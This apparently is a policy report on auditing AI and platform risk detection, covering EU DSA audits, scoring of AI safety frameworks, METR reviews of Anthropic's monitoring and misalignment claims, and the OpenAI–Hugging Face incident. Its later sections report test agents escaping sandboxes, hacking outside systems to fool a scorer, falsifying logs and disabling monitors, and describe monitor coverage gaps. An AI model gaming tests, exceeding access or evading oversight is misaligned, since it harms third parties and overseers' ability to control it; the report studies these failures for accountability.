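The companies' benchmarks for protecting minors seem to have become less arbitrary. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on the subject, and in 2026 most companies compared their processes with them, which they hadn't done the year before. Snapchat added two risks to its assessment: children under 13 getting onto the platform and criminals recruiting children through it. Meta wrote that it had "fully integrated" the guidelines. An auditor would still have to test Meta's statement, but can now test it against a standard that Meta didn't write.

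Pornhub again refused to verify the age of every visitor. It argued that age checks would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this reasoning and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

FTI's conclusion is good evidence that an auditor can give a failing grade to the client who pays it, which pollution auditors in Gujarat rarely did before the experiment there. However, anyone can visit Pornhub and see whether it checks ages, so FTI could hardly have reported otherwise. Pornhub kept its policy after the first failing grade. The audit identified the problem, but any pressure to fix it had to come from the Commission, which had opened its own investigation into Pornhub's protection of minors in May 2025.

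Other figures in the 2026 documents are harder to use. TikTok reported that it labeled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir note that TikTok didn't say clearly whether this was all the AI-generated video on the platform. TikTok would have labeled nearly all of it if the total was 80 million videos, but only about a quarter if the total was 300 million. TD Bank's alert counts also couldn't be compared with a known total.

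A company can also identify a risk correctly but attribute it mainly to others. X acknowledged that AI makes sexual fakes of real people cheaper to produce, but wrote mostly about images that people make elsewhere and then post on its platform. X was under investigation at the time over sexual images that its own chatbot, Grok, allegedly made of people without their consent.

### How the Commission's cases compare

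The Commission can act without an auditor's report. It can demand information, open an investigation and issue preliminary findings, which the company can contest before a final decision. Fines can reach 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

The European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act in December 2025. It fined X €120 million for misleading blue checkmarks, a poor public archive of advertisements, and obstacles for researchers who wanted data. Outsiders could observe all three problems, and the Commission didn't have to judge whether X had assessed its risks well to reach its decision.

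The Temu case is closer to a test of detection. In July 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Temu's risk assessment was inaccurate because it relied on general information about the industry instead of information about Temu's own marketplace. The Commission used evidence from a mystery shopping exercise, in which testers pose as ordinary customers, to conclude that shoppers were very likely to come across products that broke EU rules, including baby toys and small electronics. An auditor who only read Temu's assessment could have called it complete, but the test purchases gave an independent measure of what it had missed.

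In November 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings about Temu's checks on unsafe products. *Temu faces EU fine of up to 6%* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission thinks Temu penalizes individual stores but not the traders who run several of them, so a trader can lose one store and keep selling from another. The Commission also found that product test reports often go unchecked. The first fault is in the control's design and the second is in its operation. Counting closed stores would make enforcement look good without revealing either fault.

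AliExpress has had to pay €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products, according to Scott and Jahangir. The European Commission (2026) announced in November that it had preliminarily found TikTok in breach of the act.

Counting each of these cases as a miss by an auditor would be unfair, because the Commission and the auditors often examine different periods, some findings are still preliminary, and the Commission chooses platforms it already suspects. The Commission can also spend years on one question, while an auditor has to cover every duty annually. But the Temu case in particular suggests that the Commission gets its best evidence by testing results directly, which the audit rules permit but don't always require.

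In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA, after OpenAI declared 159.1 million users in the EU. OpenAI must comply by the end of December (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*), and its first audit should follow within about a year. The audit will cover the risks that the ChatGPT service poses to its users and to public life in Europe. It may not cover what OpenAI's models do inside the company, where much of the detection that the American state laws require takes place.

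### Scoring what AI developers promise

For most AI developers, outsiders still have little to review beyond the published safety frameworks. Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

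The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. These four areas have equal weight. A company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention it, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing it. One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the four areas, and another did it for governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores, and the published report includes the reasoning for each.

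Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, OpenAI's scored 33%, and Cohere's scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that combined the best provision any company had adopted on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a lot by copying each other.

The results were especially poor in some areas that matter for detection. No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified. None set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them, so an auditor could not report that a safeguard had fallen below the company's own standard.

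The audit scores varied widely. Stelling and colleagues distinguish internal audit, by staff independent of the people they check, from external audit and review:

| Company | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | 25% | 90% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% |
| xAI | 10% | 10% |
| Meta | 0% | 10% |

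G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, promised yearly external audits of whether it follows its framework. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write that framework, so readers may want to check G42's scores against the published reasoning. OpenAI promised outside tests of its security and safeguards but no audit of whether it follows its framework.

Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer would have no mandate to check whether Anthropic's own risk reports were right. Anthropic still scored 75% because the criterion measures whether a company commits to outside review, and most companies committed to less.

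All 12 companies scored zero on letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and publish them without interference. This matters more than the number of audits, because a company that can suppress bad reports can commission many audits and still keep the problems they find from the public.

Stelling and colleagues state that they measured companies' documents, not their conduct. A company can therefore score badly despite good practices if its framework is thin, or score well on a well-written framework that it ignores. The scores also depend on what the researchers chose to measure. They put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it also counted things like published safety research.

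### How the promises had changed by late 2026

Anthropic has since replaced the policy that Stelling and colleagues scored. According to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, abandoned the company's commitment to slow or stop on its own if it couldn't show that risks were under control. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the company's record and lists safety measures that had cost it money, including strict limits on biological uses of its models. Mowshowitz summarizes Amodei's view as being that the policy changes are necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is valuable when the technology changes every few months, but an auditor can only hold a company to commitments that remain in its policy.

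Anthropic and OpenAI now each have two frameworks. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to accompany its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 alongside its older Preparedness Framework. Calvin complains that Anthropic's newer framework is weaker than its older one and contains nothing binding on models that Anthropic uses internally.

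Having two documents complicates an audit, because state law binds the company to the one it publishes for legal purposes, while its staff may work from the other. An auditor could then find that the company fully complied with a framework few of its engineers have read, or that a team breached that framework while following the stricter document.

The most ambitious new promise is to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. In September 2026 Amodei called on every frontier developer to do this and committed Anthropic to doing so at once. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started with six people from METR. They can use almost the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, on company hardware and with desks in its offices, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's published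 analysis of risk. This goes well beyond the White House Accord, which only requires companies to hire an auditor.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In early 2026, METR ran a pilot that covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that AI agents inside these companies might escape their developers' control.

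The most revealing of these reviews, published on 20 October 2026, covered the part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) about misalignment. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In its pilot report the year before, it had called the risk of sabotage very low.

Anthropic built its conclusion from several claims, each meant to hold even if some of the others failed:

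- The models are unlikely to be good at doing serious harm covertly.
- The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about should do little harm.
- The models very probably have no severe misalignment that Anthropic has missed and that affects their behavior generally.
- If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes METR's review as relatively lightweight. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and didn't have the later, employee-like access. They could see what Anthropic had withheld from the public, but they couldn't search its logs or question its engineers at will. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and its comments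 led only to minor changes that didn't affect METR's conclusions.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, which was the first of Anthropic's claims. It put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

The reason risk is low matters because it may not hold for the next model. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is capable of causing one, has harmful aims, and gets past the safeguards. If there is a 1% chance that the model is capable, the risk can't exceed 1%, even if the model is certainly misaligned and the safeguards never work. If the next model has a 50% chance of being capable, keeping the risk that low depends on alignment training and safeguards. A developer can thus be right that risk is low today even if its detection process is poor.

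On detection, METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. The second judgment matters more for a detection duty, because if a process would report low risk whether or not the risk was low, its report is no evidence that the risk is low, however carefully staff followed the procedure.

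Anthropic had already conceded some of this in its list of limitations, which includes the possibilities that models have stronger covert abilities and recognize tests more often than it believes, and that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow. METR and Anthropic therefore disagreed less about what could go wrong than about how much confidence was still justified.

### What the redactions hid

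After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version did disclose gaps. ai.rud.is (2026), a blog on the report's security lessons, notes that about half of the text that Anthropic's agents handled passed through one of its main monitors at some point. Software then filtered out false alarms and sent about 50 agent sessions a week to researchers for review. Monitoring didn't cover all use of agents, and there were simple ways to turn it off.

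A model trying to avoid detection would have an incentive to act in the half that this monitor didn't read. Other monitors may cover some of that half, but the public version doesn't include enough information for an outsider to tell how much.

Anthropic described the specific weaknesses only in the unredacted report, to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data. This was a sensible precaution, because the details could help someone disable the monitoring. But the redaction also made the monitoring look better than it was. A regulator therefore needs someone who has read the full report, even when a developer redacts in good faith.

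METR had also tested the monitoring directly. In February and March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks trying to get around it and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic had fixed by August. A review of policies would probably not have identified such specific faults to repair.

Preparing for an outside review can uncover problems too. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its model Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 test transcripts to look for such cases.

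Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this scan did not cover a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Claude's review is much stronger evidence than the first scan, but an outside auditor would want people to reread a sample because a Claude model judged the conduct of Claude models.

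### More access, less evidence

On 5 November 2026, METR's embedded team published its first results, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The team had seen far more than the October reviewers but could publish less of its evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help competitors. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and its agreement with Anthropic let it disclose how far those conclusions depended on redacted material.

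The same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

The August report's description of the speedup is a good example of what access adds. The public version put it at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just under two, called it more likely too high than too low, and added that a speedup above two was plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was accurate, but readers could easily have concluded that Anthropic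 was well below two.

Critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this role. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not a meaningful check. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and points out that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted.

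METR's harsh judgments in October and November make it hard to dismiss as a captive reviewer, though a more distant reviewer might have been harsher. The objection that METR lacks authority is stronger. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't end its supervisors' access, and their agency can fine it. If METR found something alarming, it could publish a redacted warning and hope that Anthropic or a state official acted on it.

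### What the Midas Project found in public documents

Outsiders can detect some failures without any access to a company's internal information. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the evidence, which comes from comparing OpenAI's framework with what the company published about its models.

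In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each risk, it would place the model in one of three tiers, and the tier would determine which safeguards the model needed. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. The safety documents for these models didn't mention the tiers for any of the four risks.

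OpenAI published assessments under its older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyberattacks. But the Midas Project points out that this framework includes no assessment of loss of control, the danger OpenAI had recently been warning about.

OpenAI told *Fortune* it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. The company described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and the newer framework as an explanation of how its practices align with legal requirements. This is a poor answer to the specific charge, because explaining how two documents relate doesn't supply a missing assessment.

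OpenAI could have a better defense if it assigned the tiers internally, because it would then have followed that part of its framework and the dispute would be about publication. It would still have a problem under SB 53, which requires the report accompanying a large developer's new model to summarize the catastrophic risk assessments the developer made under its framework. OpenAI might also argue that its other evaluations covered loss of control under a different name. The Midas Project can't settle either point from public documents, but California's attorney general could demand the internal records.

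The possible penalty is small and uncertain. If a court treated each of the three releases as one violation, the maximum would be $3 million. If it counted each missing tier separately, the maximum for the 12 violations would be $12 million. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

Stelling and colleagues found similar gaps at xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing the model's tests, although xAI's framework had committed the company to sharing evaluation results. The draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks when it came out in July 2025, and the final framework, published the next month, omitted them. Anyone who had saved the draft could see the change, but nobody outside xAI could tell whether the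 test results had caused it.

The Midas Project could make its allegation because OpenAI had committed to a tier for each model and each risk. By contrast, Google DeepMind's framework says that safety measures "may be updated if deemed necessary", and no outsider could catch the company breaking that promise.

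## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident as a test of detection and enforcement

The Midas Project had only public documents, so it couldn't find out whether OpenAI's detection caught anything. In July 2026, during internal tests, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The evidence from this incident is much better. OpenAI has published a dated account, outside investigators have read the agents' logs, and California's attorney general has sued.

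The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, but it intended each agent to work alone and without open internet access. Many agents found ways to exchange messages and get online anyway, and hundreds joined an attack on Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on the test. An internal research model drove most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public, played a small part.

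### What OpenAI's staff saw, and when

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, which describes several earlier chances to notice the problem:

| Date | What came to light inside OpenAI | Who knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team | Nothing that OpenAI describes |
| 27 June | A security alert about scanning inside the research network | On-call responders, who traced it to ExploitGym agents and a message board | Advised that the test could continue |
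| 5 July | An alert after a shared software server failed | Incident responders, who found that agents had gained administrator control of it | Took the server offline, revoked credentials, rebuilt it and restarted tests on 7 July |
| 11 to 13 July | No reported alert about the attack on Hugging Face | Nobody, by OpenAI's account | Tests continued |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's public notice of an intrusion | OpenAI staff | Asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
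| 19 July | A security alert about unusual account activity | Security responders | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Responders at both companies | Connected the two investigations |

Staff had therefore seen agents communicating and getting online without permission about six weeks before the attack. The responders on 27 June had recognized the message board, but OpenAI says that on 5 July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the board or why it mattered. The information was already inside the company but hadn't reached the people who needed it, so a more sensitive monitor wouldn't have fixed this.

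The decision on 27 June is more understandable than it looks in hindsight, because ExploitGym asks agents to hack and responders might reasonably expect some scanning. The 5 July findings were harder to dismiss, but the responders treated them mainly as a server fault. They closed the known weaknesses, reported one to the software's maker and let the tests resume. Staff at Davis-Besse had similarly kept cleaning the plant's air coolers without finding the leak that was clogging them.

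The response on 19 July was also slow compared with the agents' pace. The alert arrived at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43 the agents were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37.

The technical report acknowledges that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published the same day, says they "should have". The blog post is more candid because it admits that staff had enough information to act.

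### Which company raised the alarm

Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that its own AI-assisted monitoring had flagged the intrusion. The company said it had informed law enforcement but didn't know which model was behind the attack.

Five days later, in its first public statement on the attack, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered "this anomalous activity internally". It also acknowledged that Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack when the two companies' teams made contact.

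The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* gives a different version. It alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only days later, after Hugging Face informed it of the attack.

The technical report describes two intrusions by the agents, which mostly reconciles these accounts. Hugging Face detected the one on its own servers. OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned a later intrusion into OpenAI's network, and responders did not connect the two at first. The next day they asked Hugging Face to replace some credentials they had found, and Hugging Face replied that it had already done so. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realized both companies were investigating the same incident. Willison's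 timeline, which follows a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, puts OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face on 16 July, a day earlier than the technical report.

OpenAI's July statement was thus misleading about the first intrusion, which it was describing, though accurate about the second. The complaint also simplifies events, since it leaves out the alert of 19 July, and OpenAI could not have learned from Hugging Face's public notice that its own agents were responsible.

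OpenAI took nine days from the first breach of Hugging Face's servers to connect the attack to its agents. It might have taken longer if the agents hadn't gone on to attack OpenAI itself. But Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, so it might have made the connection on its own.

### Whether the new monitoring would have caught it

OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and they might have helped. They covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but they didn't run on these tests. This was a coverage failure like TD Bank's, where the software never examined most payments.

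OpenAI has since extended the monitors to all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It claims the system it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". An auditor could check much of this claim by running the monitor on the stored logs and recording when it first raised an alert serious enough to page someone.

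The timing is plausible. According to the technical report, the agents got back online just after midnight on 8 July and first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July. The monitor would have had to page someone before 04:38 on 10 July, more than two days after the agents got back online. If the breach instead began when agents found and tested Hugging Face users' credentials on the morning of 10 July, the deadline would be almost a day earlier. An auditor would need OpenAI to say which event it meant and which "initial relevant activity" the monitor would have caught.

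A bigger problem is that the deployed monitor may have been improved with this incident in mind. To review past logs, OpenAI increased its monitor's recall (the share of real problems it flags) for the kinds of behavior that had occurred in the incident. If the deployed monitor includes those improvements, a successful rerun would show that it can find an attack its designers had already studied, but it might do much worse on the next attack.

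The auditor could therefore run both the current monitor and the one OpenAI had before July. If the older monitor also raises the alarm in time, extending its coverage would have been enough. If only the current one does, OpenAI also had a miss-rate problem, and the monitor needs testing on incidents that nobody used to improve it.

OpenAI has some evidence that is less exposed to hindsight. It ran a separate review system, which it already offers to customers, on logs from the incident. In preliminary experiments, this system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each log tested. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the report, also concludes that reasonable monitoring, including the kind OpenAI routinely runs on its public products, would have caught the agents.

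A rerun should also count false alarms. Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that detecting trouble in one log is different from raising useful alerts across millions. Suppose a monitor reads 50,000 agent sessions and wrongly pages someone about 1% of them. At half an hour each, the 500 false alarms would take 250 hours to clear. Responders with that workload might well dismiss the real alert, so a test on only the logs of the agents involved in the incident would overstate how well the monitor works.

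The outside investigators received start and end times for each agent's log but no times for individual actions, so they had to estimate when each action happened. Most logs lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and at least 7% contained outputs that agents had falsified. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately received. An auditor would have to find out whether the monitor receives the same logs that the investigators did. The missing times matter less, because an error of a few minutes can't change whether an alert came a day early.

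A rerun can't show what people would have done with the alert. On 27 June the responders received a correct warning, investigated it and let the test continue. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind a severe alert if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This rule would probably have helped, but it only works if OpenAI's staff follow it when it delays their own research.

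### What six days inside OpenAI allowed

The outside investigators were two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms on which they worked.

OpenAI first planned a two-day visit at the end of July, then invited the investigators back twice in August, for a total of six days on site. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and read more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

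The return visits gave the investigators enough logs to estimate the scale of the attack. At first, they had only about 285 logs, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the third visit, they had about 1,300, covering the great majority of agents that had used the main message board. They estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

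The investigators also disagreed with OpenAI about why the agents broke into Hugging Face. In July OpenAI said it was to steal test answers. The investigators concluded that the agents did it mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many agents had already found a way to produce the right answers but wrongly believed the scorer would reject them. An outsider with only OpenAI's first statement could not have discovered this motive.

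However, OpenAI had agreed with the investigators on seven questions, all about how the agents behaved and why, and had set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the logs the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. Their scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, so they couldn't assess why staff let the test continue on 27 June or whether the new monitoring would have worked. They hadn't seen OpenAI's technical report before publication and didn't check its claims.

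OpenAI could also remove any nonpublic information except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report. The investigators say that, apart from omissions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers have to trust them on this, though their judgment is better evidence than a company's own assurance.

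Many of the logs ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also produced about 5% of the activity under investigation. They left a large amount of data out of one draft chart, invented differences between two sets of logs, and played down an agent's attempt to add malicious code to a Hugging Face project under an innocent description. The investigators caught these errors but expect they missed others. They also can't rule out that the model misled them deliberately.

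A critic commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong calls this method "laughably unacceptable" if models really are scheming together. The critic also objects that the investigators had no access to the main model. They couldn't rerun it with one condition changed, for instance to see whether agents with solvable tasks would also have joined the attack. OpenAI says it had blocked its own researchers from accessing the model too. Someone who replied agrees that the limits were surprising but points out that OpenAI let the investigators return twice when their initial access proved inadequate.

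The critic is right that the investigation couldn't rule out coordinated deception, so it is weak evidence about the most dangerous possibility. It is much stronger evidence about how many agents took part and what messages they exchanged, because people could trace a sample of the messages back to the logs. No team of three could have read the logs unaided in six days. Using another developer's model, or having people reread a random sample, would have reduced the risk of shared bias.

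The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They say this affected some of their decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to enter wouldn't face this pressure, because their access wouldn't depend on an invitation.

### Why SB 53 probably didn't require a report

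OpenAI publicly disclosed the attack a day after linking it to its agents. California's SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report the attack to the state, because the attack doesn't clearly fit any part of the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

SB 53's categories for loss of control and for unauthorized access to a model's weights both require death or injury, and nobody has reported any from this attack. There have also been no reports of harm on the scale that the law calls catastrophic.

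The category for models that deceive their developer is the most open to dispute. The exemption for tests that provoke deception probably doesn't apply, because ExploitGym was designed to test hacking. Wijk and colleagues also found that at least 20% of the agents whose logs they read were clearly interested in tampering with those logs. But the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer, and Greenblatt (2026), a short summary of the investigation, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that the category didn't apply.

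The gap arises because SB 53 mostly defines an incident by the harm it causes. An agent that breaks into a hospital's network and damages nothing shows the same failure of control as one that shuts down the ventilators, but only the second clearly triggers a report. A state could close the gap by requiring a report whenever a model gains unauthorized access to someone else's system. That would produce more reports, some of them trivial, so the law might allow a short form for minor cases.

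Even a broader definition would not settle when the 15-day deadline starts. OpenAI's responders knew on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal server, but they didn't realize until 20 July that the company's agents were involved in the Hugging Face incident. If the law counts from the day a company understands what happened, a developer that escalates incidents poorly gets more time.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to covering the attack, because its duty to report serious cybersecurity breaches applies even when no one is hurt. But Küsters thinks the incident likely falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules, since the act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. A regulator might dispute this for GPT-5.6 Sol's role, because OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June. If Küsters is right, European officials weren't entitled to a report about the main model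 either.

### Subpoenas and California's lawsuit

State attorneys general used older laws instead. Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall issued a subpoena on 24 August over what he called OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) defines the intrusion partly as the events described in OpenAI's blog post. It also covers anything related to those events, but Alabama still had to start from the company's account.

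California also issued subpoenas. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The unfair-competition law covers unlawful as well as misleading business practices, so the state could in principle use a breach of SB 53 to support that claim.

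These are the state's main allegations, which no court has yet decided:

- OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped their testing environment.
- It assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, although it knew that its safeguards were inadequate.
- It failed to follow its own internal policies.
- It recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing".
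- It refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications.

OpenAI's reports support part of the first allegation. They confirm that staff saw warning signs and that the chain-of-thought monitors didn't run on these tests. They don't establish that OpenAI knew its safeguards were too weak. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the environment before the agents got out.

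The complaint's introduction doesn't identify the internal policies. This matters because SB 53 binds OpenAI to its published framework. If OpenAI broke a commitment in that framework, the state could seek a penalty under SB 53 even though the attack wasn't a reportable incident. Breaking an unpublished rule would not violate SB 53 in the same way, but it could still help the state show that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading.

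The figure of 80 is also hard to interpret because it could include both an agent that briefly visited a forbidden website and one that broke into a company. OpenAI said in late July that it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack, though its review was still under way. The complaint alleges that OpenAI and others have since identified similar attacks on outside systems, including foreign government databases that hold health information. Outsiders can't tell how many of the 80 OpenAI's own monitoring caught without a list that gives the date, severity and method of discovery for each. The state says OpenAI withheld this kind of detail.

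OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the published reports and stronger safeguards, and said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to share information. His claim of constructive engagement contradicts the state's account of the subpoenas. A judge could settle the dispute by comparing what the state requested with what it received.

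Pusateri is right that the problem isn't unique to OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have said their models hacked real systems during pre-release tests. But similar failures at other companies don't explain why OpenAI let the test continue on 27 June or show whether its public assurances were accurate.

According to Boone, the complaint also says that in early October OpenAI reported finding that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If so, even a perfect rerun of the July logs would not show whether the monitor would keep running while an agent tried to switch it off.

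The older laws may give the state stronger remedies than SB 53's capped fines. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up profits from the practices he calls risky. The state also doesn't have to show that the attack meets SB 53's definition of an incident, though it does have to persuade a judge that testing AI models inside a company can be a public nuisance. Public nuisance claims more often involve pollution or blocked roads.

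The state took almost four months to sue, and much of what the public knows about OpenAI's missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself. OpenAI's own findings now help the state's case, which is the problem Arlen and Kraakman described. The state could make developers less wary of investigating themselves by seeking lower penalties for those that disclose promptly and fully. According to the state, OpenAI was open about the one attack that Hugging Face had already made public, but much less open about the others.

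## How an audit could test whether detection works

No outsider had the job of checking OpenAI's claim that its new monitoring would have caught the July attack in time. An auditor could check such claims routinely, without waiting for an attack, if developers had to describe their monitoring precisely enough for someone to prove the claims wrong.

### Turning a vague duty into testable statements

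Suppose a developer's framework promises to "monitor internal use for catastrophic risk". The developer could keep that promise with almost any monitoring at all. A testable version would specify what activity the monitor covers, what triggers an alert, who must decide what to do and by when, and which records the developer keeps. For example:

| | Vague version | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
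| Coverage | "We monitor internal use" | The monitor reads every session in which an agent can run code on company servers, including safety tests |
| Trigger | "Concerning behavior" | Any attempt to switch off logging, obtain new credentials or reach the internet without permission raises an alert |
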